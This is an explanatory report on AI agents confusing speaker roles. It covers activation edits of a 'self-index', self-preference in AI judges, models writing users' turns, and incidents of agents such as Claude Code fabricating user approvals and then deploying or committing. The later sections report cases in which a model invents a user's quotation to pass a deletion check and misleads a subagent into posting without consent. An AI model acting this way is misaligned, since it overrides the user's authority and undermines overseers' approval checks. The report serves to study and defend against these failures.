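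Throughout the study, an answer counts as correct if it matches the role assigned to the text. The researchers supplied every text, so when Qwen3.8-27B answers "you", it identifies the role correctly even though it didn't write the text. They chose this test because a deployed model's context is its record of what it wrote. The ability is useful to Dana as long as the harness keeps that record accurately. It offers no protection against a forged assistant message, because a model that relies on the role tag will accept the forgery as its own.

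### Removing and installing the index

To find out whether models use the index, the team edited it. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which a text's activations differed most between its assistant and user versions. They then changed the activations by the rule

x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

where x is the activation being edited, y is the activation at the same place in the other version, and B holds the eight directions. The edit copies y's values along those directions and leaves the rest of x alone. Removal gives an assistant message the values of its user version, and installation does the opposite.

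On the texts used for the edits, Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning attributed 80% of its own messages and 4% of user messages to itself. Removal eliminated that gap. Installation closed 65% of it, so the model attributed about half of the user's messages to itself. The researchers made the same edits in six models, testing Qwen3.8-27B both with and without reasoning. Removal always reduced self-attribution to 7% or less. Installation varied more, closing only 9% of the gap in GLM-5.3-Flash.

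The edits did little other damage, as the models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers at least 93% of the time. Editing eight random directions usually had little effect, but in MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B it removed 36% of the gap, which makes the result for that model less convincing. In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, most of the effect came from the tokens that close the message, which suggests that those tokens carry the information about whose message it was.

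An agent has to act correctly given who said what, but it rarely has to answer questions about authorship, so the team also devised a number-guessing game without such questions. One player, the setter, thinks of a secret number and the other guesses it. Early in the game, one player announces their role, for example with the message "I'm the setter for this game." If this is an assistant message, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead"; if it is a user message, the model should guess a number.

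In trial games without edits, gpt-oss-20b always took the correct role. Removing the index from its own announcement reduced how often it acted as the setter by 53 percentage points under one system prompt and 36 under another. Adding the index to the user's announcement raised that rate by 56 and 72 points. Removal made gpt-oss-120b take the wrong role in every game. Random edits changed the rates by at most 2 points.

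Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently. Without reasoning, it still acted as the setter after removal, and installation changed its results by only 5 and 25 points. It probably has another way to work out its part, since the edits left the role header unchanged. MiMo and EXAONE could not be tested in the edited games because they nearly always acted as the setter, whoever had made the announcement. Both were classed as recognising their own messages when asked, so a correct answer about the speaker does not guarantee correct behaviour. The team did not test any model that lacks the index in the game, so it is unclear how often such models would mistake their part.

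### Recognising one's own writing

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) defines self-recognition as a model's ability to distinguish its own output from text by people or other models, and self-preference as favouring its own output. The paper uses "self" without implying that a model has any notion of itself. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time without special training. Self-preference grew as fine-tuning improved recognition.

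Later tests have mostly found less evidence of self-recognition. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models judged whether they had written a text. Most scored below the 90% they would have got by always answering "no". They were close to chance when asked which of the ten had written a text.

In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) explain how a model can seem to recognise itself without doing so. They asked five commercial models whether individual pieces of code were their own. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on a model's own code and on others' code, was 49 to 58%, where guessing gives 50%. When given two solutions and asked to pick its own, GPT-5 was right 82% of the time against Grok 4 Fast. Always picking the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time on those pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly in 84% of its pairs with DeepSeek-V3 but in only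 32% of its pairs with GPT-5, whose code is usually longer. Across 14 pairings, a model's success rate correlated at 0.93 with how often its own solution was the longer one.

Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and documentation and gave variables standard names. Most of the results fell to chance, yet a trained classifier could still tell most pairs apart. The code therefore contains evidence of authorship that models do not use when asked. Their activations may also contain such evidence. According to *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a simple classifier can use a model's activations to separate the model's own summaries from human ones, even when the summaries are very short. Since the other summaries were written by humans, the classifier could be detecting machine-written text in general.

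Editing a model's activations can also change whether it claims or denies having written a text. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes how Ackerman and colleagues found a direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations that can be used to do this. The method resembles the Sydney team's edits, but Ackerman and colleagues found their direction while studying the recognition of written text, not the assigned role.

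*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when text they did not write is inserted into their own turns. In one example, the researchers inserted an assistant message arguing for blockbuster games into a conversation with Claude Opus 4.5, which normally prefers indie games. They then asked the model whether any of its earlier content had been inserted. Opus 4.5 noticed insertions that went against its preferences in 9 to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never flagged untampered text. Under the strongest prompting, it caught 95% of inserted reasoning.

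Without that prompting, Opus 4.5 accepted most words inserted into its turn as its own. It still often returned to its usual answer, without mentioning that anything was wrong. Unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model reported tampering, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can check text in their turn against their earlier internal intentions, which is one possible mechanism.

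Longer records of agents' work gave less consistent results. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 labelled almost all the coding transcripts it saw as not its own, including most of the successful ones it had produced. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to label a transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. Some apparent recognition came from hidden tags that a testing tool had inserted into GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a clue. Asking an agent afterwards whether it took an action is therefore less reliable than checking a log.

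### Leniency towards one's own work

A model may judge an action less strictly when it treats the action as its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code changes and agent actions for correctness or risk. The models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in an assistant turn than in a user turn. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a malicious instruction. The effect was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, and weak or absent for work by other models or people. It therefore seems to depend on role and real authorship together.

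The bias also made the ratings less informative. Their score for distinguishing working code from faulty code, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.99 when the code came in a user turn, 0.92 when the model rated code from its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same turn. Dana's coding agent would review its own four-line change better if it received the change as new material in a user turn.

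Telling a model that it wrote something has a much smaller effect. Anthropic tests this because it uses Claude models to review transcripts of other Claude models, and a lenient reviewer could amount to collusion. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Mythos 5.1 graded the same transcripts of unacceptable behaviour about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude, rather than another company's model, had written them. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias.

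Anthropic calls this favouritism "self-recognition bias", but a model can show it without recognising its own writing. In the April version of the test, Anthropic used transcripts from a smaller model that was not among the graders, so that the graders could not recognise their own style. Claude Haiku 4.5 still showed measurable favouritism, while scores from Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 shifted by less than 0.2 points. These small shifts fit Khullar and colleagues' finding that an explicit statement of authorship has little effect on its own.

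Studies disagree on whether models also favour their own work when they aren't told it is theirs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger preference for outputs that the judge identified as its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that self-preference was no longer significant after controlling for quality and how strictly each judge scored, though labels naming the source still shifted scores. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. It also cites Yang and colleagues' comparison of 20 judges, in which eight favoured their own outputs and nine marked them down.

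### How the self-index fits with the role probes

Both the Sydney team and Ye and colleagues changed the tags on a text while keeping the text constant, and both found that the tags affect the activations. Both teams tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. In the Sydney study, these models identified as their own 78% and 97%, respectively, of the messages in their own role, and none of the messages in other roles. In Ye and colleagues' study, style outweighed the tags when the two conflicted.

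These results are compatible because the Sydney texts were neutral descriptions that didn't sound like any particular role. With few other cues, the two gpt-oss models relied on the template's markings.

Ye and colleagues could separate user from assistant text in every model they tested, while 12 of the Sydney team's models had no self-index. Both results can hold because the studies set different standards. A probe can work if the roles differ along some direction, even slightly. The Sydney team required the assistant version to be further from the other two versions than those two were from each other. A model can fail that test and still carry usable information about roles. The Sydney study also included no tool messages, so it does not show whether a model with a strong self-index can distinguish a web page from its user.

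Neither team measured how the self-index changes when a message's style conflicts with its tag. If style shifts activations along the directions that the Sydney team edited, a user message written like an assistant's reply could have the same effect as installing the index, and gpt-oss-20b might attribute the message to itself. The poor results on recognising code do not rule this out, because those tests required a model to distinguish its own writing from that of other assistants, while confusing a user's message with an assistant's requires only recognising how assistants generally write.

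## Writing the user's turn

A model that has asked Dana "Shall I deploy it?" may go on to write her answer, because in the interviews, forum threads and scripts that models learn from, someone else's reply usually follows a question. A base model, trained to predict text but not to chat, writes both sides of a conversation. After a question and an answer, it may write another question, answer that too, and continue until it reaches a length limit. Chat training suppresses this at one point, the end of the assistant's turn, by making the end-of-turn token more likely and everything else, including the first words of a user's message, less likely. The user's words are usually not training targets, so nothing in this training directly removes the model's ability to write them.

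### How the safeguards fail

Three things normally keep a model within its own turn: its training to end the turn, the stop token that the software checks for, and the harness.

Training makes a model likely, but not certain, to stop at the end of its turn, and the chance of at least one failure grows over a long job. If, for illustration, a model failed to end its turn once in a thousand times, and the failures were independent, a job with 500 turn endings would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of at least one failure. After such a failure, the agent may write Dana's answer as part of its own message.

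The stop token can fail to end a turn even if the model produces it correctly. The software has to be configured with the token that ends a turn, and people who run open-weight models often set this themselves. If the setting is wrong, the model keeps generating past the token. The tag that opens a user's message comes next in the format, so the model may produce a real user tag and then write the user's message itself.

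A harness can also write the user's turn itself. In May 2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* that messages they had never sent were appearing in a session. Cursor's staff confirmed that the program sometimes added "Your previous response was interrupted. Continue from where you left off" after a reply that was already complete. The model then continued, using up the customer's quota.

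### A label that no stop token catches

Developers using Claude once had to write the speaker labels as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Create a Text Completion*, the reference page for an interface it has since deprecated, tells them to format prompts as alternating turns that begin with "Human:" and "Assistant:". Generation stopped whenever the model produced a new "Human:" line, so a model that began to write the user's turn produced only the label.

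Special tokens now mark the turns, and Anthropic describes its models as normally stopping "when they have naturally completed their turn". If a model writes "Human:" in the middle of its own turn, the label consists of ordinary tokens, which don't signal the software to stop. The model may later mistake the text that follows for the user's words, since the style and the label suggest a user.

Developers can still add "Human:" as a stop string, but this would also cut the agent off when it had a good reason to write that string, such as when quoting an interview or editing a file of sample chats.

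### Claude Code's messages to itself

In *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, Edward James Young (2026) described this failure in Anthropic's coding agent. Over a couple of days in April, Young and another user left Claude Code running in a loop to monitor the training of other models. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human:" and then acted on it. Some of these messages were instructions to change how it monitored the runs, which it followed. Young gave two examples, one from Claude Opus 4.6 and one from Opus 4.7.

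A reply to the post contains a similar transcript from Opus 4.6 in late March. The agent had asked whether to commit its work (save it to the project's history) and whether to update a settings file. A notice then appeared that a background task had finished. The agent's next message began "Yes, please commit", approved the update too, and specified a new default for future experiments. The agent had started reading a file when the user interrupted to say they hadn't typed that message. The agent agreed and said it had changed nothing.

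In the Cursor report, an agent running on Opus 4.7 offered options A, B and C, and a fake user message then appeared. It contained the label "Human:", a date and time, and "I choose B" in Chinese, all inside the tags Cursor puts around a user's request. The agent treated it as the user's choice. Cursor's staff explained that the model sometimes repeats those tags in its output, where they can look like a real message. They later said the false interruption notices had become much less common, but they were still tracking the fake messages.

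All of these are anecdotes from people who noticed the problem. Nobody counted the sessions in which it did not occur, so the anecdotes can't show how often it occurs.

People replying to Young offered several explanations, including that the model had misread or garbled the tags and continued as if it were inside the user's turn. This explanation fits the March transcript, in which the invented answer has no label. It fits Young's cases less well, because the model wrote "Human:" first, which would be unnecessary if it were already continuing the user's turn.

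Another commenter suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to predict users. Someone objected that any base model can already do this, and that the tags normally suppress the ability. That explains how the model can write a user's turn, but not why the tags failed to prevent it in these sessions. In an earlier attack that may help explain the failure, researchers made a chatbot repeat the word "poem" several hundred times, after which it drifted into other text, some of it copied from its training data. A monitoring loop is also repetitive, but nobody in the discussion tested whether repetition was the cause.

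The most worrying suggestion was that the model invents user messages through a kind of motivated reasoning. A model that invents the user's permission to skip a test can cheat while still appearing to follow instructions. Testing this would require comparing the invented messages with what the model stood to gain from them, and the thread has too few examples. The model could also have produced "Yes, please commit" simply because it was a likely answer to the question before it.

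### The user's voice

OpenAI had disclosed a related failure in speech two years earlier. GPT-4o processes text and audio in a single network and generates speech directly. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports "rare instances" during testing in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. These were not necessarily cases of writing the user's turn, because the model may have been giving its own reply in the user's voice.

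OpenAI trained the model on a set of preset voices and added a classifier that checks the audio as the model produces it. If the voice doesn't match the chosen preset, the system ends the conversation. In internal tests the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false (a precision of 0.96). OpenAI didn't report how often the imitation itself occurred. Text has no equally simple check, because a typed "yes" from the model looks the same as one from Dana.

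### Giving a model the user's turn on purpose

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested how well 11 open-weight models, with 0.8 to 397 billion parameters, could write the user's side of a conversation. Each model answered a question from one of five benchmarks, covering school mathematics, expert science and instruction following. The researchers then added the tag that opens a user's message and let the same model continue.

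They counted the result as a genuine follow-up if it reacted to, referred to or built on specific content in the conversation. For example, after GLM-4.7 wrote two cover letters, it replied as the user that the concise version was too long. GPT-5.4-mini judged the outputs, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 90.5% of cases (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

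The table gives results for some of the models on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (expert science questions). The software always takes the most likely next token at temperature 0, and draws tokens at random according to the model's probabilities at temperature 1.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Follow-ups on GSM8K, temperature 0 | Same, temperature 1 | Follow-ups on GPQA Diamond, temperature 0 | Same, temperature 1 |
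|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 13.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 1.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% | 0.5% | 12.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.3% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% | 35.4% |

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that this ability, which they call interaction awareness, is decoupled from task accuracy. The better evidence comes from temperature 1, where interaction awareness scores on GSM8K vary more but still show no steady relation to model size or accuracy. At temperature 0, nearly every GSM8K score is close to zero, so there is little variation for accuracy to predict. On GPQA Diamond, however, the two gpt-oss models wrote follow-ups on 17 to 21% of questions at temperature 0, while Qwen3.5-397B, which answered far more of the questions correctly, did so on 0.5%.

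Temperature 0 probably makes the models look less capable than they are, because a user could give many sensible replies to an answer, each with a small probability, while there is only one exact copy of the original question. The Qwen models restated the previous turn in 78.5% of their outputs, and Qwen3.5-27B did so for every GSM8K problem. The gpt-oss models mostly repeated the assistant's answer or kept checking it (70.2%), and GLM-4.7 often wrote planning notes in the assistant's manner (43%). In these outputs, gpt-oss and GLM-4.7 were continuing as the assistant under a user tag.

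To check that the measure responds to the conversation, the researchers cut off at least the last quarter of each answer. On GSM8K, the rate of genuine follow-ups rose from 1% to 55% for GLM-4.7 and from 0% to 24.2% for gpt-oss-120b, and many of these asked for the rest of the answer. Qwen3.5-27B still produced none. In another test, the researchers ended the answer with a general question such as "What do you think?" On one instruction-following benchmark, this raised gpt-oss-120b's rate from 1.3% to 25.7%, but Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 7.7% to 4.7%. So for some models, ending on a question, as Dana's agent does, makes a convincing user's reply much more likely once a user's turn has begun.

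Training can also change the scores. Shekkizhar and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on only the assistant's replies in about 5,000 examples of longer collaborations. Its follow-up rate on the same instruction-following benchmark rose from 1% to 48%, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. A version trained by reinforcement learning kept its accuracy and reached a follow-up rate of 10%. The researchers accept that the low scores may partly reflect training on single exchanges, in which a user's tag always opened a new question.

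These rates measure how good the user's turn is after the software has opened it, not how often a model opens one unprompted. A low score is also not a safety problem in itself. If Dana's agent wrote her turn and just repeated her original request, it would waste some time, but a fluent "yes, go ahead" could put the change live.

Auditors also have models write the user's turn to uncover information the models have learned to withhold. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) explain in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that training in secrecy may apply mainly to the assistant's role.

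### Simulated users who turn back into assistants

Developers often test an agent by having a second model play the customer instead of paying people to do it. This second model may return to its trained role and start helping. *ToolSandbox* (2024), an early benchmark of this kind, describes a case where the simulated user "became an assistant instead". Its designers found that models struggled with the reversed roles, so they told the simulator that the agent was another user, "User B".

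In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured how often models fail to stay in the user's role when writing the user's turn. In each of 2,000 test conversations, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The model under test then writes the user's next message. It counts as staying in role if it doesn't try to answer the question.

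| Model playing the user | Kept the user's role |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.9% |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 63.3% |
| Llama3.2-1b-Instruct | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.2% |
| UserLM-8b, trained to write users' turns | 94.0% |

The ordinary assistants thus left the user role in roughly 20 to 60% of conversations. In both the GPT-4o and Llama pairs, the larger model did worse, which Naous and colleagues interpret as a sign that better assistants make worse simulated users. Two pairs of older models are weak evidence for a general rule. The test also has no human baseline, and a real person asked to answer might well guess. Even so, the gap between GPT-4o and UserLM-8b is too large for the scoring to explain.

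Naous and colleagues made UserLM-8b by training a base model on about 344,000 real conversations to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from an assistant model. They describe base models as neutral, able to learn either role. The choice of user simulator also affected how well GPT-4o scored as an assistant on coding and mathematics tasks. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

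The problem persists in newer models, though recent figures are less specific. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* that GPT-5.4 scored 0.575 on a test that combines keeping the user's role with other measures, against 0.930 for an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained to simulate people. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), human reviewers found errors by the simulated customer in 40% of retail conversations, 47% of airline ones and 16% of telecom ones. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same type, GLM-5.2 made an error in 62.8% of simulations with one agent, and an error that affected the result in 23.9%. Both benchmarks count every kind of error, including invented details, so neither gives a separate rate for role slips.

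In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the model. They had Qwen3.5-9B reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's, and took the average difference between the two sets of activations as a "user" direction. Adding that direction in one layer while the model wrote requests raised the requests' likeness to real users' messages from 1.5 to 3.8 on a scale of 1 to 5. Subtracting it lowered the score to about 1.

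Over a long simulation, the model's activations moved away from the user direction, which is consistent with the model drifting back towards the assistant's role. Strengthening the direction throughout is not yet a remedy, because the steered model gave up on conversations more often, as real users do, but rarely at the right moment. In simulated mathematics tutoring, steering also exaggerated the behaviour the model was instructed to show, by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real students.

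## Acting on approval the user never gave

A fabricated approval is permission that a model attributes to the user though the user never gave it. It can be a whole message in the user's style, such as "yes, deploy it", or a short quotation that appears nowhere in the conversation. It does no damage until the model acts on it. Most of the public reports concern Claude Code, though this may partly reflect how many programmers use it and publish what they see.

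### The reported cases

The programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) described two cases from late January in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*. He had run Claude Code for months with its permission prompts switched off, and had taught it to deploy his small websites. In one case, he asked it to open a local preview of a draft article and list the five worst typos. It found five, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the draft with the typos still in it. When Dwyer asked whether it had really just done that, it replied "Ha, no that was your message!", corrected the typos and deployed again.

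In the other case, Claude was looking for cheap flights and had not covered every route. It asked whether to search again, then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer. In that answer, it thanked Claude, picked out an $875 fare from Amsterdam to Johannesburg, and promised that Dwyer would check the missing routes by hand on a travel site.

Dwyer returned to the subject in April, in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026). He had seen the error a few times in one day and then not again for months. Meanwhile, someone on Reddit had posted a session in which Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" and then claimed the user had given the order. (An H100 is an expensive Nvidia processor for AI work.) Many people replied to both reports that nobody should give an agent so much access. Dwyer thinks this misses the point, because confusing who said what is a separate fault from missing permission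 limits. The commenters' advice is still sound, since tighter access would have reduced the damage in either case.

The fullest record, Daniel Janus's *Claude Conversation Log* (2026), comes from a session on 16 March in which Claude Opus 4.6 was translating a language-processing program from Haskell to Clojure. After a long struggle with a file format, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and listed seven finished parts. The next five messages were headed "User", but they were automatic notices that four of Claude's background commands had stopped early and one had finished. Claude then wrote "Yes, go ahead and commit! Great progress. The decodeFloat discovery was key." and began its next message with "Committed."

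Dwyer's article describes this as Claude treating its own question as the user's approval. The log shows that Claude also wrote an answer to the question and acted on that answer.

A newer model produced a related error. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) summarises an issue users filed with Anthropic, in which the model invented both tool output and a user instruction. Claude Code had started several tool calls at once. When one failed, the harness cancelled the others, whose results came back empty, and the model then supplied the output it expected. Some users reported that going back to Opus 4.7 fixed the problem. This account is second-hand, and its author sells a handbook on such failures, so it is weaker evidence than Janus's log. In both cases, the model needed a particular piece of input that was missing from the messages it received.

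### Harness or model

Dwyer first thought the harness was labelling some of Claude's internal reasoning as user messages, which would explain why Claude was so sure that he had written them. He became less certain after readers reported similar errors elsewhere, including on ChatGPT's website. The cause matters because programmers can correct faulty labels in the harness, but that won't help if the model misreads correct ones.

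Someone with the raw log could usually tell whether the user gave approval. The log consists of every request as the harness sent it, including the role tags, and everything the model generated in reply.

| What the raw log contains | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The model's own words, returned to it under the user's tag | The harness mislabelled them |
| The model's own words under the assistant's tag, which the model then obeys as the user's | The model misread a correct label |
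| An automatic notice under the user's tag, followed by an approval under the assistant's tag | Both contributed |
| No approval anywhere, though the model cites one | The model invented it |
| An automatic message that the harness itself accepts as consent | The harness, even if the model makes no mistake |

Dwyer published screenshots of his two cases, but they do not show the tags. Claude insisted that he had written the message, but this does not show whether the message was mislabelled or the model judged the speaker by style, as the role probes suggest many models do.

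The wording is more informative, because the message thanks Claude and promises to visit a travel site by hand. Reasoning normally works through a task from the assistant's side and would not include either. A labelling fault can change who appears to have written a message but not its contents, so the model must have produced text in the user's voice before any such fault could matter. The harness may have made the error worse afterwards, but it can't be the whole explanation.

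In Janus's log, the false approval appears under the heading "Claude", so the harness recorded its author correctly. The notices before it appear under "User", so both the harness and the model contributed to the error. Unlike in the failures to stop described earlier, Claude ended its turn properly after asking its question. The harness then added five notices as user messages and started the model again. In ordinary conversations, the user's message after a question nearly always answers it. Here none of the five messages did, and the model wrote the answer itself. Replaying the session with the notices under a different role would test this explanation.

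In the March transcript from the replies to Young's post, a background notice also came between the question and the false approval. The terminal marked the approval with the same bullet as Claude's other messages and used a different mark for the user's input. When the user objected, Claude replied that the message had "appeared as if it came from you". A model that inferred the speaker from the message's style would be expected to say this, but a wrong tag in the request would have led to the same reply.

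Even Janus's log is incomplete, because it is a readable export that leaves out tool calls. At one point Claude writes "Plan approved" with no message from Janus before it. Claude Code has tools through which users approve plans and answer some questions, so a real decision by the user can reach the model as a tool result. In cloud sessions of Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products, a hook (a script that the harness runs automatically at a set point) could replace the user's answer before the model read it. According to Anthropic's changelog, hooks can no longer do this. Role tags can guarantee little in such a product, and a model that relied on them alone would treat automatic notices as Janus's words and his genuine approval as tool output.

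Some of Dwyer's readers had noticed the errors mainly when a conversation neared the limit of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Janus's session does not fit this pattern, since a usage report from soon after the commit shows 228,000 tokens in a window of 1,000,000, or 23%. That is still a lot of text, and the only earlier entry under "User" was Janus's opening request. Length may therefore contribute well before the window is full, perhaps because the user's own words are so far back, but one session is not enough evidence to establish this.

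The reports about ChatGPT and other interfaces suggest that no single harness is responsible. They don't clear harnesses in general, because developers have confirmed several faults in which software mixed up people and machines:

- In June 2026, Anthropic fixed a fault in Claude Code that treated messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other online services) as keyboard input. In auto mode, where classifiers handle most permission decisions in place of the user, such a message could approve a pending action.
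- In software that connects Claude to other programs, timvisher-dd (2026) traced a fault with the opposite effect. The user typed "yes", but a leftover model turn about a finished background task was still waiting in the queue, so the reply concerned that task instead.
- A Cursor user reported in *Raw xml pre-filled message after /loop* that an internal task notice had landed in the box where users type. Cursor's staff said that the program had not sent it anywhere. Had the user pressed Enter, it would presumably have gone out as the user's own message.

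These faults presented a machine's message as a person's, or lost track of a person's message. None of them produced a fluent new sentence such as "Great progress". In the best-documented cases, the model wrote the approval itself when the harness ran it again before the user had answered.

Models do not always make this mistake. In *Claude Code transcript*, from the site of the programmer Simon Willison, an automatic check found that Claude had not uploaded a commit and sent it a request to "push these changes to the remote repository". The request began with the name of the script that sent it. Claude noted in its reasoning that the user had not approved the push, and it kept waiting. This shows that Claude can keep an automatic request separate from the user's consent, though one example cannot show that including the script's name made the difference.

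### What Anthropic's monitoring found

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, has the best available figures on how often models act on approval the user never gave. Anthropic automatically monitors its internal traffic, which includes staff members' real work and test sessions.

In one session, Fable 5.1 had to count how many alerts in a row had gone without a human response. Although nobody had responded, it claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Anthropic places the case in a class of "somewhat harmless but erratic behaviors", found in less than 0.001% of monitored completions (individual model responses). The class also includes errors unrelated to speakers, such as getting the end of a web address wrong.

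Anthropic found less innocent cases, in which Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user wanted. These made up less than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion that would free computing power for its experiment. It passed the check by supplying a made-up quotation from the user that began "Bypass limit for deletes please". The user had sent an approval message of some kind, but not those words.

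In another case, a user told Fable 5.1 to "post" a review of a code change. It passed the job to a subagent, which refused to post without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 wrote in its reasoning that the subagent "refused because a peer's message isn't consent", and that an instruction in the opening user prompt of a new session might count as the user's. So it started another subagent with a message that gave the user's name, claimed that the user had written the review and all six of its comments, and told the subagent not to ask for confirmation again. The user had written none of the review. Auto mode blocked the command.

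In the review case, Fable 5.1's reasoning distinguished a peer's message from the user's consent, but the model then set up a situation in which the subagent would make the attribution error. The deletion case is harder to classify, because Anthropic does not report whether the model took the quotation to be real. In both cases the invented words removed an obstacle, which fits the suspicion, raised in the discussion of Claude Code's "Human:" messages in monitoring loops, that models invent permission when it helps them finish a task. Janus's case gives that suspicion little support, because Claude committed more work later in the same session without asking, and so had little to gain from inventing an approval.

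Anthropic also measures a broader category, input hallucination, defined as inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or past user turns. An investigator model put each Claude model through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a separate judge model scored the results. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models did. However, it was more prone than Opus 5, and about as prone as Mythos 5, to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. It was also slightly more prone than Opus 5, but less prone than Mythos 5, to bypass a step that required human approval. A model can apparently get better at reporting what the user wrote while becoming less strict about permission.

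These scores don't show how often models fabricate approvals, because they combine invented user turns with invented files and tool output. They are also better for comparing models than for predicting how often errors will occur in real use, since Anthropic chose many of the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic says the simulations have limited coverage of very long sessions and multi-agent work. Janus's case arose in a long session, and the review case involved subagents.

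A rate of 0.001% sounds negligible, but agents generate a great many completions. For illustration, suppose that a company's agents produce 200,000 a day and that exactly 1 in 100,000 contains an invented message from a user. The expected number is

200,000 × 0.00001 = 2 per day

and the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If one in 50 of these messages led to a harmful action, the company would have such an action about every 25 days.

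The real figure could be lower, because Anthropic's percentage is an upper limit for a whole class of behaviour of which invented messages are only a part, or higher, because it covers only what the monitoring detected. The percentage is also a share of all completions, including those in which no approval was needed. Suppose that only 1 completion in 1,000 reaches a point where the agent needs permission, and that both of the day's invented messages occur at such points. They would affect 2 of 200 decisions, or 1%. Dana could judge her risk better from a rate per decision than from a rate per completion.

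### Telling the model that nobody has answered

In July 2026, Anthropic changed the notices that Claude Code sends to the model when a background task ends, so that they explicitly state that no human input has occurred. According to Anthropic's release notes, this prevents the agent from acting on fabricated approvals in the transcript. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.204 to v2.1.205 Major Updates* (2026), published on 9 July, lists the new wording among the release's safety changes.

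The change addresses the sequence in the two March transcripts. If a background test finishes after Dana's agent asks whether to deploy, the notice will now make clear that Dana has not replied. This may help, since plain statements about who was speaking changed which role the model assigned to a piece of text in the probe experiments on gpt-oss-20b, and the script's name may have helped Claude in Willison's transcript.

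The release notes give no error rates from before and after the change, so its effect is unknown. The change also depends on the model taking account of a sentence, and the model could still write an approval after reading it. The change would not help where no notice comes first. Dwyer mentions no notice in either of his cases, and the quotation in the deletion case was a response to a check.

Anthropic's June fix provides stronger protection because the harness no longer lets messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks approve an action in auto mode, regardless of how the model interprets them. Systems that keep binding approvals outside the transcript rely on the same principle.

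### Damage, blame and records

The harm in the best-documented cases was small. Dwyer's typos were online briefly, and a programmer can undo a commit. The same error could do much more damage with a different command, such as the order to tear down an H100 server. In incidents Anthropic logged internally, agents deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager models, not to confusion about speakers, but a fabricated approval could lead to the same actions. Asking for confirmation is the usual safeguard against an overeager agent, but it fails if the agent can supply the confirmation itself.

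People may also get the blame for orders they never gave. Dwyer knew he had not told Claude to publish his typos, but a colleague on a shared project might find only the agent's statement that he had. Questioning the agent does not resolve this. Claude contradicted Dwyer but agreed at once with the user in the other March transcript, and neither reply was based on a check of the tags. In quick tests that Young calls preliminary, Claude Code also appeared to discard the model's reasoning from earlier turns. If so, a model asked to explain an invented approval has to guess at its reasons from the remaining text.

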